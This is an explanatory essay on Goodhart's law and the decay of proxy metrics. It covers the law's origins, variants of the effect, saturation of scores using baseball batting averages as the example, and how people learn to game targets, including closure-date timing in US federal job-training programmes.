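# Goodhart's law and the useful life of metrics: why proxy measures decay and how to schedule their review

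## Goodhart's law and the useful life of a metric

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Teachers, hospital managers, civil servants and programmers have since applied it to almost any number that someone is trying to raise or lower. Most of them read it as a warning about targets, but some managers take it to mean that any metric will eventually stop being useful, so an organisation should set a date in advance for reviewing it.

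A company runs a telephone helpdesk so that customers get their problems solved and stay with the company. The manager cannot look up how well the helpdesk meets that goal, but can look up the share of calls that staff answered within thirty seconds. That share is a metric, which is a number that an organisation collects regularly and uses to make or judge decisions. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for a goal that it does not measure directly. Once the company asks its staff to answer 90% of calls within thirty seconds, or pays them for doing so, 90% becomes a target.

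The useful life of a metric is the period during which it improves the decisions people chose it for. Decay is the loss, over time, of its ability to inform decisions about the goal. Suppose a manager tracks the percentage of enquiries a team answers quickly, as a proxy for problems solved. When the figure is 60%, the manager moves two people to the morning shift. It rises to 75%, which gives the manager some reason to keep them there. A year later, the figure is 97% every week and nobody has changed the rota in months. Whether the metric has decayed or was a poor proxy from the start depends on how one interprets Goodhart's law.

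### From Sydney to the popular version

Goodhart made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Central banks had been basing policy on whichever measure of money had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The sentence is now usually found in the reprint of the conference paper, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. Decades later, in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a "humorous, throwaway line" with "just some limited empirical observation" behind it.

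The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came from the study of universities. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic, traced it from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin, who wrote on accountability in 1996, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audit in British higher education, contains the sentence now usually quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

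Goodhart's sentence is about a regularity, a relation between two quantities such as quick answers and renewed contracts, which tends to break under pressure. Strathern's is about a single measure, which goes bad when it becomes a target, and Strathern does not qualify the claim with "tends". Neither sentence gives a time scale. Strathern's next line, which appears in the Unintended Consequences blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, comes closest: as good examination performance turns into an expectation, it becomes a poorer "discriminator of individual performances". A measure that loses its value gradually like this can have a lifespan.

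Taken literally, Goodhart's claim that "any" statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure is too strong. Unintended Consequences gives a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Frequent hand-washing was associated with less communicable disease before governments took an interest. Governments then promoted hand-washing through rules for food workers and lessons in schools, and the association held because clean hands prevent disease. A metric that counts a true cause of the goal can apparently withstand a good deal of pressure, though a count of hand-washings that staff report themselves might not. The example is a reason to doubt that every metric must decay.

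### A reading about time

In the Commoncog essay *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, the business writer Cedric Chin complained, according to Changelog, that the law describes a phenomenon without telling anyone what to do about it. In a January 2023 forum comment on the essay, a reader who signs as Roger described a use for the law. Roger's colleagues often wanted to get a metric right once and never worry about it again, and Roger found Goodhart's law a good way to talk them out of that. Roger read the law chiefly as a warning that every metric has a lifespan and, sooner or later, "will become useless as a decision aid".

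Whether a metric is useless depends on what it is used for. Roger lists four uses from ITIL, a body of guidance for running IT services, and links to a Simplilearn training page, *Measurement in ITIL MALC*, that explains each of them. People measure to direct activity towards agreed targets, as when the helpdesk manager puts more staff on the phones. They measure to identify when to intervene, such as when the figure drops on Tuesday afternoons. They measure to gather evidence that justifies a course of action, such as recruiting two more staff. They also measure to validate a decision already taken, for example by checking whether the new phone system helped.

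From there the argument runs through what can happen once somebody has picked a metric. Roger allows three possibilities:

- The metric improves until it reaches a point where the organisation is no longer improving it, and from then on it gives no new information.
- The metric does not improve at all, so the organisation has chosen something it cannot influence, and the metric is useless.
- The metric gets worse, so some feedback is swamping whatever the organisation does to improve it.

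Roger concludes that organisations will always need to replace their metrics, so they may as well review them regularly, drop the ones that have stopped helping and add others that suit current decisions. Roger argues that they should look for the metric most useful for whatever is most critical at the moment, rather than the "right" one. The comment gives no review interval and no data. It is one practitioner's argument, and it depends on whether Roger is right about the three possibilities.

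### Expiry date or review date

The argument reached a second audience on 26 October 2024, when yagizdegirmenci (2024) posted *Goodhart's law isn't as useful as you might think* to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and founders. A user called skmurphy told readers to skip Chin's essay and work from Roger's comment, which skmurphy pasted in full. Another user, turtleyacht, took from it the practical rule of mentioning an "expiration date" the next time metrics come up. skmurphy preferred a "re-evaluation date" that "allows enough time to judge the impact and efficacy ...", with corrections where necessary and a new date for each correction.

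If nobody acts, a metric with an expiry date lapses on that date, while a metric with a review date stays in use until someone decides whether to keep, repair, replace or withdraw it. An expiry date therefore requires anyone who wants to keep the metric to renew it, which is a good way to stop a dashboard filling with figures that no one uses. It works poorly for a metric whose value lies in rare warnings, because after a year without an alarm the metric can look useless. A review date carries the opposite risk, that people postpone the review and a stale metric stays in use.

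Either kind of date also differs from a target's deadline. For example, one of Simplilearn's sample indicators is a 10% rise in customer satisfaction with incident handling over the next six months. The target expires after six months, but the satisfaction score behind it may be worth collecting for another ten years.

Chin, who posts on Hacker News as shadowsun7, was unconvinced by the idea of setting dates for metrics. Chin asked how anyone could tell on the day whether things had improved when "every metric wiggles wildly", and how a company that had trouble with customer support three months later would know whether its change was to blame. skmurphy answered that this resembled any other decision record, where people set a day to check whether a policy has worked as expected, and that simple rules updated by judgement do better than over-elaborate models. Chin's questions are fair, and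 a date alone does not answer them. They also make the choice between an expiry date and a review date matter more than it first seems. When the numbers are noisy, many reviews will be inconclusive, so the metric will be dropped by default if it has an expiry date and kept if it has a review date.

### The law as a fixed defect

Plenty of readers give time little or no part in the law. In yagizdegirmenci's thread a user called godelski argued that every measure is a proxy and none lines up perfectly with what people are after. Even a ruler only approximates a metre. The newsletter post *goodhart as epistemologist* takes a similar line on schools: what people call "teaching to the test" ought to be called "not testing for the outcomes you want". On this view the helpdesk chose an imperfect number on day one, and a review a year later can only bring to light what was already true. (godelski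 did add that the usefulness of metrics changes with time, so even this camp does not leave the calendar out altogether.)

Dividing Goodhart's law into variants helps show how much of the trouble is there from the start. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four ways this happens and note that several often occur together.

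The simplest model of the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law is M = G + ε, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ε is normally distributed random noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M favours both high G and lucky noise, so on average the selected cases do less well on the goal than on the metric. If G and ε vary around zero, independently and by the same amount, the expected value of G is exactly half of M. The best estimate for a team that scores ten points above average on the metric is then five points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided", and it is present the first time anyone selects by the metric. If nothing else changes, the right discount is still one half in the tenth year, so the effect is a reason to discount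 a metric but not to set an end date for its use.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from optimising a measure depends on how the discrepancy between the goal and the measure is distributed, and in particular on the distribution's tail, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it damages the goal. The strong version is more likely when the tail is long. Their result concerns how hard people optimise the measure, not for how long.

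**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that held among ordinary scores fails among extreme ones. A simple rule may have fitted the middle of the range, the only part anyone had seen, or a different process may take over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. At the helpdesk, customers may well be happier at 80% than at 60%, but staff can get from 95% to 99% only by cutting conversations short. The weakness exists from the first day, but it lies outside the observed range, and reaching it may take a year of steady improvement. *Embedded Agency* describes the change as sharp and often without warning, so a chart may not show it in advance.

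In the **causal** form, the people in charge break the link between the metric and the goal through their own actions. For example, scores on two school tests might correlate because some pupils are better at tests in general. If a teacher then drills the whole class in test technique, the correlation is likely to fall, because general test-taking skill no longer varies among the pupils as it did. Similarly, builders relying on a wind-speed model might put up so many windmills that they change the wind. This can happen even if nobody misunderstood anything. The effect begins with the intervention, which may come in the same week as the metric or years later.

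The **adversarial** variant requires other people with aims of their own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". To game a metric, people have to learn which number counts, find a way to move it and decide that it is worth the trouble. Radix UK's *Big data* describes target figures that improve over time as frontline staff learn how to make the numbers look good. Because this learning takes time, the calendar is a fair rough guide to when a metric needs review, although with a bonus at stake the learning may take only weeks.

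Only the regressional variant is active from the first day in every case. The extremal variant takes effect only once scores have moved far enough, and the causal and adversarial variants only once somebody acts. The formulas include selection, intervention and response, but not time. These three tend to accumulate over months, which is probably why practitioners experience them as ageing (and why one can object that pressure matters more than time). The scheme leaves out drift, which is decay through changed circumstances. If the helpdesk's customers move to web chat, for example, telephone speed becomes less relevant to the goal even though nobody has optimised anything. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, drift is not a Goodhart effect.

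Roger's argument differs from the four variants more than the shared name suggests. The variants concern the link between metric and goal, whereas Roger's worry is whether the next reading will change a decision. Either can fail without the other, so whoever reviews a metric has to check both. The helpdesk's 97% figure may be tied to customer satisfaction as closely as ever and still leave the manager nothing to decide. A number that staff have learned to inflate may move every week and look informative, even though it has little connection left to the goal.

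### Do the three outcomes hold?

Roger's case is strongest for a metric that has plateaued, and it seems right when the metric is used to direct activity, since a number that always reads 97% is no help in deciding what to do next. But Roger also lists intervention as a use, and a flat metric is close to ideal for that. In yagizdegirmenci's thread, a user called kqr explained this with statistical process control, a method for telling ordinary variation in a process from exceptional variation. While results stay within their usual range, the process is the same. When one falls outside it, something specific has happened. Such outliers are "the most valuable signals we have", and they are easier to spot when the number is steady.

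As a rough example, suppose the phone system fails in one week out of a hundred, and an unnoticed failure costs the company £20,000. A weekly figure that would reveal the failure in time is then worth up to £200 a week, even though it changes nothing in the other ninety-nine weeks. If it costs less than that to collect, the company should keep it but stop discussing it at meetings. This assumes that the figure would fall when the service got worse, which it may not if staff reach 97% by picking up the phone and putting the caller straight on hold.

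A metric can therefore have a different useful life for each use. The helpdesk's figure is no longer useful for directing work, but it may be good for years as an alarm, and it could be used again for validation when the company next changes its phone system.

The claim about a metric that does not move is weaker, because the metric may only need more time. If customers sign annual contracts, renewals will not show much of the effect of a change made in March until the following spring, and a manager who reviewed the metric in June would discard a good one for being slow. The action may also have been the wrong one, in which case the flat number correctly shows that the decision failed. Or the effect may be real but too small to see among the ordinary ups and downs, which is Chin's point again. An organisation may also badly need numbers it cannot influence. A helpdesk has little control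 over how many people ring on a Monday, but it would struggle to draw up a rota without the count. Such a metric is useless only for showing the effect of the organisation's own efforts.

Roger does not call a metric useless when it gets worse, and says only that some feedback is overwhelming the effort. Sometimes the effort itself is the cause, as with the cobras. A worsening metric provides both a reason to intervene and evidence to justify it, and may well be the most informative of the three possibilities. Replacing the metric at that point would mean losing sight of the problem just as it appeared, so this case does not support the conclusion that metrics must always be replaced.

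The list also has gaps. A metric might keep improving for longer than anyone cares about, or rise and fall without a trend. More seriously, all three possibilities describe only the metric and not the goal. The best-known case of Goodhart's law, in which the metric improves but the outcome people wanted does not, would look on Roger's list like ordinary progress followed by a plateau.

Any metric may stop helping with a particular decision, and its owners will not always notice, so they need to review it regularly. This is a narrower claim than "sooner or later useless", and it does not show that the metric must be replaced. skmurphy's re-evaluation date therefore fits Roger's argument better than an expiry date does.

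Roger's comment ends with an exception for metrics that people use to show they are doing a good job and to persuade others to do what they want. Many people use metrics this way, Roger says, and such metrics may be useful "forever". In his reply on Commoncog's forum, Chin called this a "rather profound" point and admitted that he understood the effects of attaching economic incentives to metrics better than the effects of attaching social ones. Roger's remedy is some degree of psychological safety, meaning that people can bring bad news without fearing for their position.

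The exception is harder to separate out than it looks, because "justify" is one of the four respectable uses. The same chart can support an honest request for two more recruits and make the department look busy. Such a metric may have stopped informing anyone's decisions about the goal long ago, and so have outlived its useful life, while its owner has every reason to call it indispensable. With an expiry date, the owner at least has to ask openly to keep it. But if the helpdesk manager takes credit for the 97% and also runs the review, the 97% will probably pass every time.

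## When a metric no longer separates good performance from bad

Suppose the company has twenty helpdesks. In the first year, the share of calls answered within thirty seconds ranges from 60% at the worst site to 95% at the best, so head office can see where to send help and whose methods to copy. Five years later, all the sites report between 94% and 98%. Every figure may be accurate, but head office can no longer learn much from them about which sites are good. This is saturation, a form of decay in which scores bunch together, usually near a ceiling, and stop separating good performance from bad. US health regulators call such a measure "topped out".

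Meyer and Gupta (1994) turned this into a general theory in *The performance paradox*. They argued that performance measures tend to "run down" with use, and that organisations respond by adding new measures that correlate only weakly with the old ones. The paradox is that organisations that care greatly about performance end up measuring it badly. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, define it as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. They stress that the paradox concerns reported performance, and that actual performance may be better or worse.

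The new measures correlate weakly with the old because managers replace a measure that no longer varies much with one that still does. A replacement that always rose and fell with the old measure would be no improvement. According to Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are weakly and sometimes negatively correlated across large numbers of firms.

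Firms keep changing their performance measures. Meyer's *Finding performance*, a handbook chapter, cites surveys by the Institute of Management Accountants in which the share of respondents who had been involved in changing their company's measurement system rose from 35% in 1992 to 63% in 1996. Over the same years, the share who thought their measures served management's objectives poorly or less than adequately rose from 35% to 43%. Meyer puts it at 33% in 2001, only slightly below its 1992 level. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because some of the turnover may have been fashion. Between 1995 and 1996 alone, use of economic value added, a measure of profit after a charge for capital, rose from 18% to 34% of companies.

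### How the differences disappear

Meyer and Gupta named four processes that make a measure less able to separate good performance from bad. One of them, perverse learning, is gaming. The other three can occur without dishonest scores, though one involves concealment.

**Positive learning** is real improvement. The helpdesks learn to forecast busy hours, and more callers get a quick answer. This makes scores bunch only if the weak sites gain more than the strong ones. If every site gained ten points, the gaps between them would not change. Weak sites often do gain more, because they can copy methods that already work elsewhere and because a site at 95% has only five points left to gain.

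Selection removes the low scorers. If the company closes its three worst helpdesks and moves their calls to better ones, the average score rises and the spread narrows, even though no remaining site has improved. Replacing weak managers with strong ones has the same effect.

**Suppression** is harder to define. *Finding performance* describes it as withholding performance data when differences persist, while van Thiel and Leeuw describe it as ignoring the differences. For example, a company embarrassed by one slow helpdesk might publish only the national average. Performance would still differ as much between sites, and head office could restore the information by publishing each site's figures. Combining results can also hide differences unintentionally. Meyer complains that measures for a whole firm or division combine what it does well with what it does badly.

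In practice these processes overlap, and *Finding performance* concedes that they are often indistinguishable. Meyer calls their shared result the "use-it-and-lose-it" principle: the longer and more intensely people use a measure, the less information it yields. The principle therefore attributes the loss to both time and pressure, but does not specify how much each contributes.

### The vanishing .400 hitter

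The most fully documented case is from baseball. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official attempts, so a .400 hitter succeeds in two attempts out of five. At least one player reached .400 in nine of the thirty seasons from 1901 to 1930. Nobody has done it in the American or National League since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941, and many fans concluded that the great hitters were gone.

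The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould suspected that the whole range of batting averages had narrowed, which would mean that the worst regular players had moved towards the league average as well as the best. In *Losing the Edge* (1983), he compared the five highest and five lowest averages in each league and year with the average for that league. The top five were 91 points above the league average in the nineteenth century, 81 points above it from 1901 to 1930, and 69 points above it over the next five decades. The gap for the bottom five shrank from 71 to 54 points during the nineteenth century, then to the mid-40s and later the mid-30s. A shortage of great hitters could explain the smaller gap at the top, but it could hardly explain why the weakest hitters also moved closer to the average.

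Gould's explanation is mostly positive learning. Early fielders did not know where to stand, and a clever hitter could exploit that. Once teams had worked out the best ways to field, pitch and bat, outstanding players had fewer weaknesses to exploit. The average did not show the improvement, because pitchers and fielders improved along with hitters, and the leagues changed the rules when either side gained too much of an advantage. For example, after the American League's average sank to .230 in 1968, the leagues lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone.

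The economist Thomas Miceli put more weight on selection. In *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (2005), he assumes that a player's batting average depends on his ability divided by the league's average ability. Suppose abilities are spread evenly from 40 to 100. The average is 70, and the best player is 1.43 times as good as the average. If better scouting then keeps out everyone below 80, the average rises to 90 and the best player's ratio falls to 1.11, although he is as good as before. The worst player's ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.89. Miceli shows that overall batting averages were .259 in both 1876–1890 and the 1980s, but the earlier period had twelve .400 seasons and the later one had none.

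Both explanations are plausible, and the narrowing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The expansion of the two leagues from sixteen teams to twenty-four during the 1960s provided a partial test. The leagues had to take weaker players to fill the new places, which on Miceli's model should widen the spread again. In the 1970s the gap at the bottom rose back to the 40s, but Gould found no matching change at the top.

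Meyer and Gupta also drew examples from health care, nuclear power, commercial banking, mutual funds and the J.D. Power quality ratings of new cars. In his later book, Meyer tracks average length of stay, cost per inpatient day and occupancy year by year at voluntary, for-profit and government hospitals. For nuclear power, he compares the ten best and ten worst plants on scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) and on how often safety systems were triggered. The financial series include the spread of yields among money market funds, banks' return on assets, and the riskiness of newly listed companies' shares as the companies age.

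Of these cases, the nuclear comparison is closest to the helpdesks because it compares the best plants directly with the worst. The hospital series compare types of owner, so government hospitals could come to resemble private ones on average even if individual hospitals still differed as much as before. For newly listed companies, a change in risk may be due more to the companies maturing than to anyone using risk as a measure.

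### When a ranking becomes mostly noise

Bunched scores can still be informative if the small differences that remain are real. To see how much is real, take the earlier model M = G + ε, where a site's score is its real performance plus random noise. If the two are independent, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is

share = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²)

Here σ_G is the standard deviation of real performance across the sites, roughly how far a typical site is from the average, and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the noise. Squaring a standard deviation gives the variance, so the formula is the variance of real performance divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Statisticians call the result the reliability of the scores.

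Suppose the company also gives each helpdesk a customer satisfaction score out of 100, and chance differences in who answers the survey add noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. At first, the real differences between sites have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their share of the variance in scores is 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. After some years of improvement, that standard deviation falls to 2 points and the share to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. More than two-thirds of the variance is now noise, although nobody has cheated and the survey is done as carefully as before.

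The correlation between score and real performance is the square root of this share, so it drops from 0.96 to 0.55. Narrower real differences are enough to produce the weak correlation in van Thiel and Leeuw's definition. They also explain some of the weak correlation between old measures and new ones, because a score that is mostly noise cannot correlate strongly with anything.

If performance and noise are both normally distributed, the chance that the scores rank two randomly chosen sites correctly falls from 91% to 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The discount for luck also needs to grow. For a site that scores five points above average, the best estimate of its true performance is 4.6 points above average in the first year, but only 1.5 points above by the fifth.

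Noise can shrink as scores approach 100%. With a sample of 250 calls per site, chance alone gives the percentage answered quickly a standard deviation of about 3.1 points when the true figure is 60%, but only 1.1 points when it is 97%. At 97%, real differences of 2 points would make up about 77% of the variation. A company can also reduce noise by collecting more data, and nine times as many calls would cut it to a third. Scores between 94% and 98% are therefore a reason to check a metric, but may not be a reason to drop it.

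Batting averages distinguish good hitters from bad less well than they once did, but most of the variation still reflects real differences. Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* extended Gould's series to 2006 and reported that, for regular players, .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. Combined with Miceli's league averages, those figures imply standard deviations of roughly 41 and 34 points. Luck alone would produce about 20 points over 500 at-bats. By this rough estimate, the share of variance due to real differences between hitters fell from about 0.76 to 0.66.

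### A good result and a poor guide

Saturation can be what an organisation wanted. A nuclear regulator wants fewer emergency shutdowns, and if the worst plants catch up with the best, the shutdown count can no longer be used to rank plants because the effort to improve them has worked. Gould, as Miceli quotes him, called the disappearance of .400 hitting in baseball "a mark of increasingly better play".

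Meyer (2003) argues in *The running down of performance measures* that as measured results improve, the differences in scores usually shrink, whether or not the underlying performance has improved. If twenty helpdesks all score 97%, they may all be excellent, or they may all have found the same way to raise the score without improving the service. To tell which, head office needs other evidence, such as whether customers still have to call back about the same problem.

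Managers who keep ranking sites by the old metric will make poor decisions, even when the success is real. Suppose the company gives a bonus each year to the two helpdesks with the highest satisfaction scores. When the real differences between sites had a standard deviation of 10 points, the two winners were on average about 16 points better than a typical site. Once that standard deviation falls to 2 points, the winners are less than 2 points better, but the bonus costs just as much. Replacing the managers of the two lowest-scoring sites becomes as hard to justify as the bonus.

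A saturated ranking can also mislead a company about whether its own decisions worked. A site that scores six points below average is probably only about two points below in reality, with the rest due to chance. If head office sends in trainers, the site's score will probably rise about four points at the next survey even if the training is useless. The manager then has a chart that seems to show the training worked, and may well send the trainers to next year's low-scoring site. The company could still use the metric as an alarm.

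Meyer and Gupta's remedy, as van Thiel and Leeuw report it, is to use several measures that are uncorrelated and varying but still comparable, together with targets and comparisons over time and between units. A second measure can pick up differences that the first no longer shows. But firms already tend to have many measures. Meyer's *Finding performance* says that 50 to 60 top-level measures are common, and mentions one firm with 117. *Finding performance* also lists stability among the qualities of an ideal system, because slow change keeps people aware of long-term goals. An organisation that follows the remedy therefore has to retire old measures as it adds new ones, but slowly enough that people remember what the measures are for.

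### Measures that keep their spread

*Finding performance* claims that "almost all" measures lose variation as people use them. The cases show that this can happen in very different fields, but they are not a random sample of metrics and do not give a typical rate of decay. In 2002, Van Thiel and Leeuw were still calling for researchers to develop and test theories to explain the performance paradox.

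Baseball shows that a metric may not decay steadily. The gap Gould measured between the top hitters' batting averages and the league average stayed between 67 and 70 points in every decade from 1931 to 1980. Baseball Prospectus found that the spread of averages fell quickly in the early years, levelled off after 1940, and then apparently narrowed again over the last three decades of its data. Someone extrapolating in 1950 from the previous fifty years would have expected too much decay.

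It helps a measure last if new people keep bringing variation. New teams bring in weaker players, and a new group of pupils takes a school examination every year, so the spread in scores doesn't depend on the same people continuing to perform differently. It also helps if the measure has no nearby ceiling. The number of new contracts a firm signs has no fixed limit, whereas the share of calls answered quickly cannot pass 100%. But a measure without a fixed ceiling can still stop separating good performance from bad, as banks' return on assets did in one of Meyer's cases.

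Some measures are useful even if they do not separate competitors. Meyer's example is the thermometer that the charity United Way uses to show how much of its fundraising goal it has reached. Organisers can compare today's total with the total on the same date last year. This comparison is useful as long as the goal stays about the same, but it would be much less useful if the charity suddenly doubled its goal.

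Envirosystems, which leases out sanitary waste treatment plants, is a more demanding case because money is at stake. Its owner, Ed Moldt, tracks new leases, ending leases and the number of postcards sent to newly listed consulting engineers, and he pays managers partly on such measures. Even so, according to Meyer, these measures predict revenue to within 1–2% over the next five to eight years, so tying pay to them has evidently not made them useless. Most organisations will struggle to find measures this good, because Moldt's are unusually close to the result he cares about, since leases bring in the revenue, and his firm has stable technology and no real competition.

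However, a wide spread of scores doesn't prove that a metric is useful. Mutual funds differ widely in their past returns, but Meyer notes that over two decades those returns had been a very poor guide to future ones. In the formula's terms, nearly all of the variation is noise. A review that checked only whether the scores still differed would keep that metric indefinitely.

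## When people learn to move the metric without serving the goal

Brian Joiner, an American quality consultant, thought that people under pressure to reach a target have three options: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. The statistician Donald Wheeler repeated the list in *Understanding Variation* (1993). Suppose a helpdesk has a target for the share of calls answered within thirty seconds. Staff can improve the system by forecasting busy hours and planning shifts around them. They can distort it by picking up in time and then putting the caller on hold, or distort the data by logging the slowest calls as wrong numbers. All three raise the reported share, so head office can't tell from it which one happened.

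Distorted data may do little harm in themselves. If head office knows that every site's figure is five points too high, it can subtract five. The harm comes when head office doesn't know, and gives the bonus to the site that inflated its figure the most. Distorting the system rather than the data usually does more harm, because staff spend time on work that doesn't serve the goal, or do useful work in the wrong proportions.

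*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) uses a simple model to show how rewarding a metric can direct effort to the wrong tasks. Each unit of effort on a task adds m to the metric and v to the goal, and an effort of e costs the worker ½ce². Someone rewarded for the metric chooses e = m/c, but the organisation would do best with e = v/c. Suppose that each unit of effort spent solving callers' problems properly adds 3 to the goal and 1 to the metric, that each unit spent answering fast adds 1 to the goal and 3 to the metric, and that c is 1. The organisation wants three units of effort on solving problems and one on speed, but it gets one on solving problems and three on speed. Staff work just as hard either way, but the value of their work, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is 1 instead of 5.

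### Why distortion takes time to learn

Staff don't usually know how to game a new metric at first. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) model a worker with two tasks who doesn't know which affects the metric more. The worker can find out by neglecting one. If the firm fails to notice, the worker has learned which task is safe to neglect and can neglect it again with less risk. People may also learn a metric's weak points by working under it, without shirking.

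The following examples suggest that people can take years to learn how to move a metric without serving its goal. When General Electric introduced peer reviews, the ratings helped identify competent managers for the first few years. Employees then learned to coordinate their feedback so that everyone could get a good rating. In the late 2000s, staff in FBI field offices learned which answers headquarters would accept in its new performance sessions, regardless of the facts. British public hospitals in the late 1990s devised procedures that met their targets but made the service worse.

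When a firm should replace a metric depends on how workers learn to game it. In the model, if they learn mainly by cutting corners and replacement is worthwhile, the firm should replace the metric at random, with the same probability in every period. Workers then have less reason to experiment, because what they learn may soon be worthless. If they learn mainly from ordinary experience, the best policy can be to keep the metric for a set number of periods and then replace it with certainty. This is about as close as theory comes to recommending an expiry date, though it doesn't specify how many months to keep a metric.

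The people who chose the metric take longer than staff to learn how it can be moved without serving the goal. Staff handle the work every day and know which actions move the number, while the designers are usually far from the work and see the rising figure they hoped for. *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* (Marschke and Courty, 2002) models a designer who cannot know, when choosing a metric, how people will respond to it. A strong correlation between metric and goal before anyone has a reason to game the metric therefore doesn't prove that it will make a good target, and an organisation may have to try the metric to find out.

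### What gaming does to the correlation

Replace the noise in the earlier model with B, the number of points that a site adds by gaming, so that M = G + B. Assume that B is independent of G, so good sites are neither more nor less inclined to game than bad ones, and let g be the variance of B divided by the variance of G. The correlation is again the square root of the goal's share of the variance in scores:

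correlation of M and G = 1/√(1 + g)

With no gaming, g is 0 and the correlation is 1. When gaming varies between sites as much as the goal does, g is 1 and the correlation is 0.71. At g = 3, the correlation is 0.5. If both components are normally distributed, the chance of ranking two random sites correctly falls from 100% at g = 0 to 75% at g = 1 and 67% at g = 3.

Collecting more data reduces noise in a metric, but it doesn't correct for gaming. If a site puts callers on hold to protect its score, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

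The correlation falls because some sites game the metric more than others. In a company where real performance has a standard deviation of 10 points, a trick might add 20 points to a site's score. If a tenth of the sites use it, g is 0.36 and the correlation is 0.86. If half use it, g is 1 and the correlation is 0.71. If every site uses it, g is 0 again and the ranking is perfect, although every score is 20 points too high, assuming scores have no ceiling. The ranking is therefore least reliable while the trick is still spreading, and a company that checks only the ranking could miss the trick once every site has learned it.

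Gaming often takes time away from real work, so it is optimistic to assume that gaming and real quality are independent. If a site would reach quality T without gaming, and gaming raises the metric M by B points and lowers the goal G by the same amount, then M = T + B and G = T − B. When T and B are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the metric and the goal is zero.

### Job training in the United States

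The best record of this kind of learning comes from US federal job training for poor people. The goal was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without the training, a figure that nobody can observe and that is expensive to estimate. The Department of Labor sponsored an experiment that offered training to a random selection of the people accepted and kept the rest out for eighteen months. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that it covered only 16 of about 620 training centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department could not practically repeat this every year for every centre, so it relied on proxies such as the employment rate at termination, the share of people who had a job on the day their centre officially closed their case.

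The US Department of Labor first tried job-placement metrics, with no money attached, towards the end of a programme set up under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act. Training centres could choose when to close a case, and someone without a job did not count as a failure while the case stayed open. The department noticed that centres were keeping some people on their books for two or three years after the last contact. The centres were apparently gaming the metrics even without a bonus, although the department was preparing to introduce one.

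The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 introduced the awards. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, put the average award in 1987 at 7% of a centre's budget and the largest at more than half. Centres could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but there is little evidence that managers paid out large bonuses. They may have cared more about funding training or about their reputations.

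To stop centres from hiding their failures, the department now made them close any case after 90 days without training. It allowed the 90 days because staff needed some time to help people find work, but this also let centres choose when to close each case. If a trainee already had a job when training ended, centres on average closed the case that day. If not, they waited and closed it as soon as the person found a job, or on the ninetieth day if the person hadn't found one. Waiting made no sense for people already in work, because about a quarter of those with a job when their case closed were no longer in that job three months later.

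Heckman and colleagues report that this timing raised the employment rate at termination to 58.3%, from the 47.0% it would have been if centres had closed every case on the day training ended. The trainees who made up the extra 11.3 percentage points did find work, but a centre could count a job as a success even if the trainee lost it a few days later.

The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to defend. A centre usually had some jobless trainees at that point who had finished training and were still within their 90 days. It could close their cases then or carry them into the next year. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64% for an award, has closed 100 cases and has 20 of these trainees left.

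- If 80 of the 100 had jobs, the centre can close all 20 cases and still finish on 67%.
- If 70 had jobs, it can close nine and finish just above 64%. A tenth would cost it the award, so it carries eleven over.
- If 60 had jobs, it has already missed the award, and it may as well close all 20 so that they don't count against it next year.

Courty and Marschke found roughly this pattern. Training centres closed jobless cases sooner when they were doing either very well or very badly against their standard, and it is hard to think of a training-related reason for this.

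The timing also seems to have harmed trainees. The centres that adjusted dates most produced the smallest gains in earnings. That comparison isn't conclusive, because a centre with poor training has more jobless leavers and therefore more reason to adjust dates. But centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the financial year, and people who received training that month gained less from it. That pattern is harder to explain by differences in quality between centres.

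### New metrics, new responses

In 1990, eight years after the law, the department began to phase out metrics based on the closing date. Investigations by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had seemed to show that these metrics encouraged centres to find people quick jobs instead of teaching them skills. The new measures included how many weeks people worked and what they earned in the thirteen weeks after closure, so having a job on one particular day counted for less.

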